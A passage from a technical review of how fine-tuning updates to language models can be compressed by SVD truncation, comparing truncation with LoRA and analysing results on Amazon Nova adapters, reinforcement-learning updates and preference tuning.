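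The combination cannot go below a ratio of 1/16, because the signs alone take that much. *D-QRELO* notes that plain truncation or rounding may be good enough for lightly fine-tuned models with small updates. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) aims for much higher compression without sample data, and uses the SVD only to compare the sums of singular values of different matrices, not to store components.

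### Truncation and LoRA at equal size

A rank-128 LoRA takes the same storage as an update truncated to rank 128 at the same precision. Ping and colleagues compared the two by training a base model both ways on the same data. They used 395,000 mathematics examples for one pair of models and 186,000 code examples for the other.

| Test | Base | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 128 | Truncation, rank 128 | Delta-CoMe |
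|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 65.4 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 2.9 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| HumanEval | 10.5 | 43.2 | 17.6 | 26.2 | 39.6 |
| MBPP | 17.7 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 42.6 | 44.9 |

On MATH, LoRA achieved 54% of the gain from full fine-tuning and truncation kept 17%, so there was a much better rank-128 update than the one made of the strongest components. The same was true of Ryu and colleagues' RoBERTa models at rank 8. On the code benchmark HumanEval, truncation did better, keeping 48% of the gain compared with LoRA's 22%.

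*D-QRELO* reports a similar comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on far more mathematics. Full fine-tuning scored 61.2 on MATH, a rank-512 LoRA scored 49.8, and a truncated update of about the same size as the LoRA scored 33.8. The combination of signs and components scored 57.4.

Xiong and colleagues compared PrinMix with a rank-128 LoRA on DeepSeek-LLM-7B, using 50,000 examples each for mathematics and code. Across four tests, full fine-tuning averaged 42.0 and the LoRA averaged 35.5. PrinMix averaged 40.8 at the same size as the LoRA and 38.4 at a quarter of that size.

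These results favour full fine-tuning followed by careful compression, but LoRA may have been poorly tuned. Ping and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0001, Xiong and colleagues used 0.00004, and neither group reports searching for the best value. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. Ping and colleagues also set α to 16, which at rank 128 multiplies the trained product by only 1/8 in the standard formula. A better-tuned LoRA might have narrowed the gap on code, and it would have widened truncation's deficit on mathematics.

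## Amazon Nova models: two fifths of the energy, nearly all of the accuracy

Truncation erased much of the accuracy the reasoning models had gained from fine-tuning. Amazon's Nova models, tested on tasks with shorter answers, lost very little accuracy, even though truncation discarded more than half of each update's energy. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald et al., 2025) reports the share of energy kept and the score at each rank, so its results show directly how well the energy share predicts the score.

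The experiments used Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, three commercial models in ascending order of capability (Amazon, 2025, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*). Micro handles only text, while Lite and Pro also take images and video. Amazon had already applied instruction and preference tuning to the base models used here.

There were two practical reasons to convert full updates into LoRA adapters. According to the Amazon Web Services announcement *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), customers could call a customised model on demand only if they had trained it with a parameter-efficient method such as LoRA. Adapters also let one server handle many customised models.

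### From an update to an adapter

PHLoRA truncates the update of each matrix to rank r and splits the result into the two thin factors that LoRA software expects:

B = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and A = √Σᵣ Vᵣᵀ.

Here the columns of Uᵣ are the r output directions with the largest singular values, the columns of Vᵣ are the matching input directions, and Σᵣ is the diagonal matrix of those singular values. A component with singular value 9, output direction u and input direction v contributes 3u to B and 3vᵀ to A. The product BA is the ordinary rank-r truncation however the singular values are divided between the two factors. If the software multiplies BA by LoRA's constant α/r, α must equal r for the update to be applied at the right strength.

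Vasani and colleagues used the same rank for every matrix. They do not report the matrices' dimensions or the adapters' file sizes, so the storage ratio is unknown.

### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | Questions about financial tables and text | 2,830 | 565 |
| MKFE | Extracting medical facts as pairs of keys and values | 1,000 | 200 |
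| MedMCQA | Multiple-choice medical questions | 20,000 | 3,683 |
| VQA-RAD | Questions about radiology images | 1,793 | 451 |
| CaptionGen | Captions for short videos | 2,000 | 500 |

The Nova models were fine-tuned for two passes in batches of 32, or about 60 steps for MKFE and 1,250 for MedMCQA, compared with 2,000 for each CLIP classifier. The updates were therefore probably small, though Vasani and colleagues don't report their size. In other models, small updates seemed safer to truncate.

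The next table gives each benchmark's main score, with the energy share in brackets. TAT-QA and MedMCQA use accuracy, and MKFE uses key overlap, the share of the correct keys that the model produced. VQA-RAD uses similarity to a reference answer, and CaptionGen uses ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with reference captions. LoRA+ is a variant of LoRA that trains B with a higher learning rate.

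| Model and test | Base | Full update | Truncated, rank 32 | Truncated, rank 512 | LoRA+, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro, TAT-QA | 0.0 | 85.0 | 83.5 (44%) | 85.0 (77%) | 82.5 |
| Micro, MKFE | 50.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 (38%) | 100.0 (71%) | 100.0 |
| Micro, MedMCQA | 0.0 | 60.5 | 60.8 (37%) | 60.9 (78%) | 60.5 |
| Lite, TAT-QA | 0.0 | 83.9 | 85.8 (42%) | 86.9 (74%) | 82.5 |
| Lite, MKFE | 49.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 (36%) | 99.0 (68%) | 99.0 |
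| Lite, MedMCQA | 0.2 | 63.4 | 64.1 (35%) | 63.8 (76%) | 59.5 |
| Lite, VQA-RAD | 23.2 | 54.9 | 58.6 (37%) | 55.0 (71%) | 57.2 |
| Lite, CaptionGen | 31.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 (36%) | 49.8 (71%) | 48.3 |
| Pro, TAT-QA | 0.0 | 89.4 | 88.0 (42%) | 89.0 (75%) | 87.8 |
| Pro, MKFE | 50.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 (36%) | 50.0 (68%) | 99.5 |
| Pro, MedMCQA | 0.0 | 69.4 | 70.0 (35%) | 70.0 (73%) | 71.1 |
| Pro, VQA-RAD | 27.0 | 56.2 | 57.6 (41%) | 57.1 (77%) | 56.6 |
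| Pro, CaptionGen | 37.6 | 48.9 | 48.6 (35%) | 48.9 (70%) | 50.1 |

The rank-32 models kept 35–44% of the full update's energy. They scored higher than the full update in seven of the thirteen rows, tied in one and scored lower in five. None lost more than 1.5 points.

The table gives little support for the clear correlation that Vasani and colleagues see between energy share and performance. Going from rank 32 to rank 512 added 32 to 41 percentage points of energy, and the score rose in seven rows, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On VQA-RAD, Lite's score fell with every increase in rank, from 58.6 at rank 32 to 57.6 at rank 64 and 55.0 at rank 512. TAT-QA was the only dataset on which all three models improved with rank.

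### Exact match and the score of 50

TAT-QA's stricter score, exact match, shows larger changes. The base models all scored zero on it.

| Model | Full update | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 512 | LoRA+, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 51.68 | 48.14 | 49.02 | 51.15 | 48.49 |
| Lite | 48.85 | 52.39 | 53.45 | 55.58 | 48.50 |
| Pro | 62.48 | 55.22 | 58.00 | 61.00 | 53.98 |

At rank 32, Pro got 41 fewer of the 565 questions exactly right, a drop of 7.3 points, and it recovered most of that loss at rank 512. Its accuracy, a more lenient score, fell by only 1.4 points at rank 32, so a lenient score can understate a loss that matters to anyone who needs the exact answer.

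Vasani and colleagues give no error bars, but the test sizes allow a rough estimate. For a score S on N questions, Amazon's technical report approximates the 95% margin as

1.96 √(S(1 − S)/N).

For Pro's exact match this is about 4 points either way. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin for their difference is almost 6 points, so the loss at rank 32 is probably real. The loss of 1.5 points at rank 512 could be due to chance. Lite's gain of 6.7 points at rank 512 is also larger than its margin, but with this many comparisons, one or two would probably exceed their margins by chance.

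Most of the other apparent gains from truncation are too small to interpret. The margin of error for a single score is about 1.5 points on MedMCQA and at most 4.6 on VQA-RAD. Vasani and colleagues also used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would change in a second fine-tuning run.

Pro's key overlap on MKFE was 100 at ranks 32 and 64, 50 at rank 512 and 99.5 with the full update. Chance can't explain the drop at rank 512, and Vasani and colleagues do not discuss it. The base model also scored exactly 50, which suggests that the rank-512 model went back to the base model's wording for half of the keys. The rank-512 model scored 23.0 for values, closer to the full update's 24.75 than to the base model's 17.0, so it seems to have kept the rest of the fine-tuning. The drop could also be an evaluation error. If it is real, adding components 65 to 512 lowered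 the key overlap, and adding the remaining components restored it.

### How much of the gain is format

The base models may have been able to do the tasks despite their scores of zero. Random guessing on MedMCQA's four-option questions would score about 25%, yet the base models scored between 0 and 0.2%. The prompts did not specify an answer format, which Vasani and colleagues say caused many formatting errors. They chose such prompts to accentuate the effect of fine-tuning and acknowledge that better ones could improve the base models' scores substantially.

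In Amazon's technical report, Micro, Lite and Pro scored 65.2, 73.6 and 77.2 without task-specific fine-tuning on FinQA, which also asks questions about financial tables and text. FinQA's questions and scoring differ from TAT-QA's, so these scores can only illustrate how much the base score affects the share of the gain kept after truncation. With a base score of zero, the rank-32 version of Pro kept 98% of its gain in TAT-QA accuracy. If a prompt that specified the format had raised the base model's score to 77.2, the gain would have been 12.2 points, and the truncated model would have kept 88% of it.

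Much of what fine-tuning taught may therefore have been the expected form of an answer. In its documentation, AWS similarly recommends supervised fine-tuning for changing a model's behaviour, not for teaching it new facts. A rule such as "give only the letter" applies equally to every question, so a few strong components could plausibly encode it. That would explain why rank 32 was enough, but we could infer little from it about harder skills. On GSM8K, where several base models already scored well above zero, truncation to about 128 components removed far more of the gain.

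Format can also affect scores on VQA-RAD and CaptionGen, even though their base scores were well above zero. A correct full-sentence answer to a radiology question may have little similarity to a one-word reference. On CaptionGen, the rank-32 versions of Lite and Pro kept 99% and 97% of the gain in ROUGE-L, but some of that gain may come from matching the length and style of the captions.

Answer format could also explain some of the cases where a truncated update scored higher than the full one. If the strong components carry the format while the tail slightly damages the base model's knowledge, truncation would keep the benefit and undo some of the harm, as it seemed to do in Dolly. Testing the base models with prompts that specify the format would show how much knowledge fine-tuning could have damaged.

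### Truncation and LoRA+ at rank 32

At the same rank, truncation scored higher than LoRA+ in ten of the thirteen rows, and its average across all thirteen was 0.8 points higher. Most of the differences are within the margins of error. The clearest is on MedMCQA, where truncated Lite scored 4.6 points higher than LoRA+. Neither method preserved Pro's exact-match score, which was 55.2 with truncation and 54.0 with LoRA+.

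This is a better result for truncation than the mathematics result, where a directly trained LoRA of the same rank did much better than the truncated update. But the LoRA+ runs may have been undertuned. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for A, the same as full fine-tuning, and 8 or 16 times that for B, and Vasani and colleagues don't mention a search for the best rate. Even so, LoRA+ scored higher than full fine-tuning on three of Pro's five tests (MedMCQA, VQA-RAD and CaptionGen), though by only 0.4 points on VQA-RAD. Full fine-tuning was therefore not necessarily the upper limit for these tasks.

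### Why energy share cannot set the rank

Choosing ranks by a fixed energy share, as Delta-SVD can, would have worked badly on the Nova models. None of the thirteen updates reached 90% at rank 512, so a 90% target would have made every adapter more than sixteen times the size of a rank-32 one, usually for no visible gain. Under a 40% target, rank 32 would have been enough for Pro on TAT-QA, where exact match fell by 7.3 points, but not for Lite on MedMCQA, where accuracy did not fall. Pro and Lite both kept 42% of the energy on TAT-QA at rank 32, yet exact match fell for Pro and rose by 3.5 points for Lite.

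Vasani and colleagues concede that energy curves alone cannot reliably determine the best rank and that finding it requires testing the adapters. Energy counts every input direction equally, whether or not the task uses it. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) says the energy in the tail gives a bound in parameter space, "not a task-loss bound".

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) found the same mismatch in open models, with three seeds per experiment. The study fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and a Gemma 3 model, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on four classification datasets. In the MLP matrices examined, capturing 90% of the energy took 73–78% of the components. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random matrix with the proportions of Qwen's MLP matrices would need about 79%, so this measure hardly separates the updates from noise. Yet for all twelve pairs of model and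 dataset, some setting that kept 5–20% of the components lost less than 2 points of accuracy. In a comparison on toxic comments, keeping random components or the weakest ones worked worse than keeping the strongest, so the order of the components mattered.

Truncation also made these models less dependent on shortcuts, such as treating a comment as toxic because it mentions a particular group. The accuracy gap between groups that fit the shortcut and groups that don't shrank by 23–68%. Sun and Troitskii picked the best setting for each combination after seeing the scores, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

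Their control experiment used film reviews and put a fixed marker in front of every negative review in the training data. The smallest model learned to rely on the marker and scored 51% on a test where the marker was uninformative, compared with 88% for its base model. Keeping only 5% of the update's components brought the score back to 87%, because discarding the rest removed the reliance on the marker. The spectrum of this harmful update looked almost the same as those of the useful ones, so nobody could have told from the energy curve that the best rank was close to zero.

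Keeping nearly all the energy doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, dropping only the weakest 5% of the components lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

A low energy share can also lead to the wrong explanation of a failed LoRA run. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow multi-step procedures such as booking a trip. A judge model rated the fully fine-tuned booking model 4.11 out of 5 for task success and a rank-128 LoRA 2.10. Dennis and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to the fact that the 128 strongest components of the full update held only 42.5% of its energy. But the Nova adapters worked with no larger a share. The explanation also fits poorly with LoRA's scores, since a rank-32 LoRA scored higher than rank 128,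 at 2.54, though it could capture at most 22% of the energy. Long conversations may still need more directions than short answers do, but running the model with a truncated update would test this more directly than measuring energy.

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) proposes choosing the rank from errors on the task's own inputs. For updates to an attention layer's query matrix, it weights the update by a sample of those inputs before truncating it. An upper curve then gives the error that a constructed update achieves at each rank, and a lower curve gives an error that no update of that rank can beat. A rank is too small if the lower curve is above the tolerated error, and the first rank where the upper curve falls below that error is sufficient. Some ranks may remain undecided, and the user still has to determine how much error the task tolerates. For an adapter like Nova's, testing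 a few ranks on held-out examples is simpler, as long as the test includes both strict and lenient scores.

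## Reinforcement learning and preference tuning: one component per matrix

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A single component of each matrix's update can reproduce almost all of the resulting improvement in reasoning, but only when scaled to about five times its original strength.

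### One enlarged component

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept the strongest component of each update and rescaled it to the norm of the full update:

(‖ΔW‖ / σ₁) × σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ = ‖ΔW‖ u₁v₁ᵀ.

The norm must be the Frobenius norm, since the factor would always be 1 with the spectral norm. The singular value cancels out, so the new update depends only on the two directions and the size of the original update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the new update needs 0.05% of the full update's storage.

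The results tables cover six models with 4 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, GLM and Llama families. Most of the training used GRPO or the related algorithms RLOO and DAPO. GRPO rates each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. The mathematics and science tests were AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, Minerva, GPQA and GSM8K. On MATH-500, the DAPO model with one component per matrix was as accurate as the fully trained model.

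The paper's abstract reports that one component recovers over 99% of the performance gains. That claim rests on a figure of 99.17%, which is the average accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. This is higher than the share of the gain recovered, though the difference is modest here. A later paper, *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that RLVR raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on MATH from 73.9% to 88.5%. Keeping 99.17% of that final accuracy would mean keeping 95% of the gain.

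Cai and colleagues got a similar figure when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base to play Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, against itself. The model's win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end, and the version with one component per matrix won 62%. Both versions scored 77% on MATH-500, which the training did not use.

### Why this is not truncation

Ordinary truncation brings an update as close as possible to the original for its rank. Rescaling gives up that closeness. Let p be the energy share of the strongest component, and set the new component's strength to λ‖ΔW‖. Its squared distance from the true update is then

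‖ΔW‖² (1 − 2λ√p + λ²).

Truncation corresponds to λ = √p, which minimises the distance. The rescaling uses λ = 1, which gives a squared distance of 2 − 2√p times the update's energy. In the DAPO updates, the top component had 19.3% of the norm on average, or about 4% of the energy. With p = 0.04, the squared distance is 1.6 times the update's energy for the rescaling, compared with 0.96 times for truncation and 1 times for discarding the update entirely.

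Suppose an update has one component of strength 2 and 96 components of strength 1. Its energy is 4 + 96 = 100, so its norm is 10. Keeping only the top component and rescaling it to that norm raises its strength from 2 to 10. The squared error is then 8² = 64 from that component plus 96 from the missing ones, or 160. The base model, which has none of the update, has a squared error of 100, so it is closer to the trained model than the rescaled version is by the error measure used in the Eckart–Young theorem.

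The component's direction therefore matters far more here than how closely it approximates the update. When Cai and colleagues varied λ, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off, peaking near λ = 0.7. At that setting, the squared distance is still about 1.2 times the update's energy.

Even with this result, the top component may supply only part of the gain in the trained model. If each component contributes to the gain in proportion to its strength, and the top one supplies a fifth of the total, multiplying it by five would reproduce the whole gain, even though the other components originally supplied four fifths of it. The paper's tests of single components fit this possibility. The strongest one worked best, but several others also improved reasoning substantially on their own. Removing only the top component from the trained model would show how much the model depends on it.

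### Comparison with other kinds of training

Cai and colleagues repeated the test on models trained in other ways. In distillation, a model learns from answers written by a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers and the stronger model guides it on them. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's, with the components rescaled to the full norm.

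| Training | Average update norm | Energy in top component | Top component only | Top 10% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 3.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.79 | 1.3% | 62.3 | 74.5 | 93.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 1.1% | 56.4 | 71.5 | 89.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 0.6% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 46.8 |
| Distillation | 21.24 | 1.6% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

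They conclude that dominance by one component is characteristic of reinforcement learning. But the five methods, ranked from most to least accurate, are also ranked from smallest to largest update. Putting the whole norm of an update into one direction could easily break a model if the update is large, but is much less dangerous if the update is a thousand times smaller. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was also ten times the rate for reinforcement learning. Comparing updates of equal size would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of size.

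The distillation scores are surprisingly low. In the table above, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B retains only 3% of its accuracy when 10% of the components are kept. When Xiong and colleagues truncated the same model's update without rescaling, it kept 84% of its accuracy on MATH-500, and the base model reached 82% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Keeping 10% of the components in the table therefore lowers accuracy far more than discarding the update would. Rescaling can't explain the loss when 90% of the components are kept, because the factor there is almost 1. The loss might arise because other weights, such as the token embeddings, were treated differently. Supervised fine-tuning usually does need more components than reinforcement learning, but these figures probably exaggerate the gap.

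*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) uses the same rescaling to study on-policy distillation. It keeps 1% of the components and restores each matrix's original norm to test the leading directions at a fixed update size.

### What one direction changes in the answers

The top component seems to work partly by changing how an answer begins. Cai and colleagues fed solutions from trained models to the base model and marked each token that the base model would not have ranked first. Solutions from models trained with reinforcement learning had few such tokens, and many of these were openings such as "Alright" or turning points such as "Wait". Solutions from models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation had many more such tokens.

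They then had the model with one component write only the first 20 tokens of each solution, about a sentence, and let the base model finish it. The result was nearly as accurate as the fully trained model. The base model could evidently already solve many of these problems once it was steered toward the right kind of solution. A single direction could plausibly encode such a general change, much as a few components may have encoded the answer format in the Nova models. It is less clear that one direction could store many unrelated new facts or procedures.

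### Predicting the rest of training

If one direction carries the improvement, it may be possible to predict the final update from early checkpoints. AlphaRL, also from Cai and colleagues, fits a straight line between each matrix's enlarged output direction and the accuracy of successive checkpoints, then uses the line to estimate the update that should correspond to full accuracy. Applied after 40% of DAPO training on Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised the average score on six tests from 46.3 to 53.3, compared with 53.4 after full training.

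Wei and colleagues got better predictions with a method called RELEX, where "rank-1" describes the updates across training steps rather than a single update matrix. They flatten the update to a matrix at each training step into one long vector, stack these vectors as rows, and take the SVD of the stack. The strongest input direction is one pattern of change shared by all the steps, and it may have full rank when reshaped into a matrix. If every step added the same full-rank matrix, the stack would have rank 1, but the update itself could not be truncated without loss. RELEX therefore saves training time but not storage.

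Both methods saw only the first 15–20% of training in the following comparison on MATH.

| Model | Base | Full training | AlphaRL | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 80.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 87.4 |

AlphaRL reached 76–82% of the gain and RELEX reached 92–100%. AlphaRL's shortfall includes prediction errors, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain one component of the final update would keep. Extrapolating the raw weights linearly, without SVD, also did well, with results of 70.4, 82.8 and 87.2.

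Researchers disagree on whether the top component moves in a straight line. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the top components of ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameters, the prediction was less accurate than the average of the values to be predicted. Cai and colleagues had reported an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit, but they measured how well directions with thousands of coordinates fit the checkpoints' accuracy, and a fit with so many coordinates can be close without predicting anything. Chen and colleagues did confirm that the top component's share of the update grows early in training, and found that it grows more under LoRA.

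### Losses outside mathematics

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested whether the tail matters during training. Every ten steps they replaced the accumulated update with its top component, added that to the base model, and continued training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The replacements lowered the training reward considerably but hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

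Ye and colleagues infer that ordinary RLVR overfits and that the tail raises reward on the training problems without improving general ability. This inference is uncertain because training reward and test accuracy are different measures. Scoring the finished models the same way on training problems and new ones would test the inference directly.

The models trained with these replacements also scored lower on SafetyBench. To check whether the repeated interruptions caused the lower scores, Ye and colleagues took five finished models and extracted the enlarged top component only once. The table shows three of these models. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which is harder, use multiple-choice questions to test knowledge.

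| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, full update | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, top component | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO, full update | 53.4 | 86.5 | 68.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO, top component | 46.7 | 83.4 | 64.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, full update | 60.9 | 61.5 | 35.4 | 45.2 |
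| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, top component | 57.7 | 67.8 | 41.9 | 66.1 |

The two models not shown lost 2.6 to 7.2 points on every test except one, where the score rose by 3 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tail preserves abilities other than reasoning.

The first three rows suggest another explanation. The starting model has no update, and so no tail, yet it beats the one-component model on three of the four tests. Losing the tail therefore can't be the whole cause, and the damage must come from the remaining component at its enlarged strength. The same component is weaker in the full update and does little visible harm there. Perhaps the tail normally cancels its side effects, as Ye and colleagues' reading would require, or perhaps the enlargement alone does the damage. Testing the component at its original strength, and the enlarged component with the tail, would help decide between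 these explanations.

Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 improved on three tests after the extraction, including a 21-point gain on SafetyBench. Its training included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues suggest that discarding the tail undid some forgetting from those rounds, but they do not report how much of its reasoning ability the model kept.

They also argue that the tail can't be noise because its singular values have the same shape in every model, falling rapidly after the first value and then declining in an almost straight line. This is weak evidence, because the singular values of a large square random matrix have a similar shape, apart from the spike at the top. The losses after extraction would be better evidence, but the enlarged component could also explain them.

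Ye and colleagues also compared a rank-1 LoRA trained by reinforcement learning with the top component from full training. The output directions were closer together than the input directions. They also report almost no similarity between the two matrices as a whole, but this second result is uninformative. The formula they print multiplies the matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result, which is near zero even for two identical matrices if their energy is spread over many entries.

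### Updates that change few weights but have full rank

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the idea of a low-rank update. It compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged to within 0.00001, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. Yet the updates had almost full rank in the four models whose ranks it reports.

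An update can easily be sparse and have full rank. The 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix has nonzero values in only 0.02% of its entries, but its rank is 4,096. Deleting entries from a low-rank matrix can also raise its rank:

```
1  1        1  1
1  1        1  0
```

The left matrix has rank 1 and the right one has rank 2, though its top component still has 87% of the energy. Rounding in stored checkpoints similarly deletes small changes, so rounding may account for part of the high rank.

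Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run, training only the weights that had changed the first time, and the model scored 72.2 on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 for the original run. More than 90% of the weights ended up the same in both models, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001. The enlarged top component, by contrast, usually changes almost every entry of a matrix a little. Very different updates can apparently produce similar gains in reasoning.

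The sparsity seems to depend more on the training data than on reinforcement learning itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left fewer than 8% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model made almost no difference (69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it).

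In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test suited to 16-bit weights and found that RLVR left 36–92% of the weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, so they see it as a by-product and focus on where the changes occur. Five runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer's query matrix, the overlap between runs was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

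These changes tended to fall outside the base model's "principal weights", the largest entries of a low-rank approximation of the base matrix. The strongest directions of the base weights also rotated very little, and their singular values barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning altered both much more. The same pattern appeared in models trained as agents and in two preference-tuned versions of Llama 3, one trained with DPO and the other with a related method, SimPO.

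Zhu and colleagues explain this in three steps. Each training step makes only a small change to the model's output probabilities, because the model learns from its own attempts. The structure of the pretrained weights steers that change away from the strongest directions. Rounding then hides the smallest changes. For the second step they rely partly on a standard bound,

|σₖ(W + ΔW) − σₖ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖, in the spectral norm,

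which means that no singular value can change by more than the strength of the update's top component.

This bound holds for a small update in any direction, so small updates preserve the spectrum even if nothing steers them. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may again come partly from the size of the updates. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) cites a measure that accounts for update size, the share of an update's magnitude that appears as changes in singular values. This share is a few percent for RLVR and at least 15% for supervised fine-tuning. If the share compares norms, a small random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would give about 1.6%, which is close to the RLVR figure.

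Experiments that restrict training give stronger evidence. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the half of the weights they classed as principal, learning was slower than under any other restriction they tried. Training the remaining weights together with all the small ones, about 70% of the total, closely followed ordinary training. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the base matrix's strongest components, was no better than standard LoRA, and its training often collapsed at high learning rates.

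They also rotated the coordinates inside two layers in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the locations of the updates depend on the base weights. It is weaker evidence that the geometry determines what the model learns, because rotating the coordinates would move the entries of even an otherwise identical update.

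These findings are compatible with the success of a single component. Its directions are the strongest in the update, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured the strongest directions in the base weights, and the two can be perpendicular. The rank reported by Mukherjee and colleagues counts weak and strong components equally. An update can therefore have one component much stronger than the rest, thousands of weak ones that bring it to full rank, and little effect on the base model's main directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that rank-1 LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning because a small adapter can supply a change away from those directions.

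### Splitting preference updates in two

The evidence that one component is enough is much weaker for preference tuning. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, the DPO model kept 62% of its accuracy with one component and 93% with 90% of the components. Without the base model's score, we cannot tell how much of the gain from tuning either version kept.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, studied rank-64 LoRA updates instead of full fine-tuning. They split each update into its 16 strongest components and the other 48, then added each part separately to the base model without rescaling. They ran DPO once with a preference for short, direct solutions and once with a preference for step-by-step ones. All tasks were synthetic. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over two wordings. The "trap" tasks penalise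 shortcuts and needlessly elaborate solutions.

| Part of the update | Direct run: similar tasks | New tasks | Traps | Step-by-step run: similar tasks | New tasks | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| All 64 components | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Strongest 16 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Other 48 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

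The weaker components had almost no effect alone, while the strongest 16 changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that the strongest components account for the dominant effect of training. But those components alone did not improve performance on tasks like those in training, where both truncated models scored far below the base model. The full update helped on those tasks only because the two sets of components worked together. Scoring counted only the text after a fixed marker, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

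Swapping the weak parts between the runs produced mixed models that behaved much like their strong parts alone, with scores differing by about 3 percentage points on average. The mixed models' scores differed by 11 and 18 points from those of the full models that had supplied the strong parts. A weak part from another run could not make up for the loss of the original one, so the weak components seem to be fitted to the strong ones they were trained with.

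Applying the same restriction during training also reduced accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues cut the update back to its 16 strongest components after every step, accuracy on similar tasks reached 16.3% and 19.8% in the two runs, compared with 27.8% and 32.5% without the restriction and 13.9% for the base model. On new tasks, the restricted models scored below the base model. This procedure is harsher than training an ordinary rank-16 LoRA, because the optimiser keeps working in 64 directions and loses part of its progress at each cut. Keeping only the weak components left every average score exactly at the base model's level, perhaps because each cut removed nearly everything learned in that step.

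## Why a few directions dominate and why the rest can often be dropped

A few components of a fine-tuning update are far larger than any in a random matrix of the same shape, and removing the others often reduces accuracy only a little. These two facts need separate explanations because neither implies the other. For example, WizardMath's update has strong leading components, yet adding several hundred weaker ones raised its GSM8K score by 8.5 points.

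### One token's gradient has rank one

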